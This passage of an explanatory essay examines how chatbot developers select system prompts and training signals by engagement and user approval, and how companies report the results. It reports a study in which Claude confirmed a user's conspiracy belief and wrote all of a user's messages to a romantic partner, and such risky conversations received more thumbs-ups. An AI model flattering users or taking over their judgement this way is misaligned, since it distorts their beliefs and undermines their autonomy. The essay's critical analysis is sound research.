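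The developers of Ash select new system prompts, the standing instructions that guide the chatbot, mainly by whether users return the next day. They chose this measure because the app records it automatically, whereas many people don't complete clinical questionnaires. Before considering live results, they exclude prompts that do worse on offline tests of safety or sycophancy. This protects users from known problems, but the developers could still select a prompt that causes a harm neither test covers.

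Direct approval has the same weakness as engagement. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, that could distort a user's beliefs or replace the user's own judgement. In some, the chatbot confirmed a user's belief in a conspiracy or wrote every message the user sent to a romantic partner. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in the feedback data, conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this received more thumbs-ups than average. Users may not recognise the harm at the time, or may want the chatbot to decide for them.

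Companies also have commercial reasons to value engagement. OpenAI wrote in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares more about whether people achieve what they came for than about how much time they spend, but that it also tracks whether they return. Two months later, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, an internal memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

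Companies also decide which results to publish. Nie and colleagues report percentage changes in engagement but not the underlying amounts, and acknowledge that model updates do not explain all of the chatbot's growth. Han and colleagues chose hearts because hearts predicted whether users stayed, but do not report whether more users stayed after the training. Only their test, of these live tests, varied the weight of a single preference signal and kept the rest of the training the same, and it measured success by the same reaction the model was trained to elicit.
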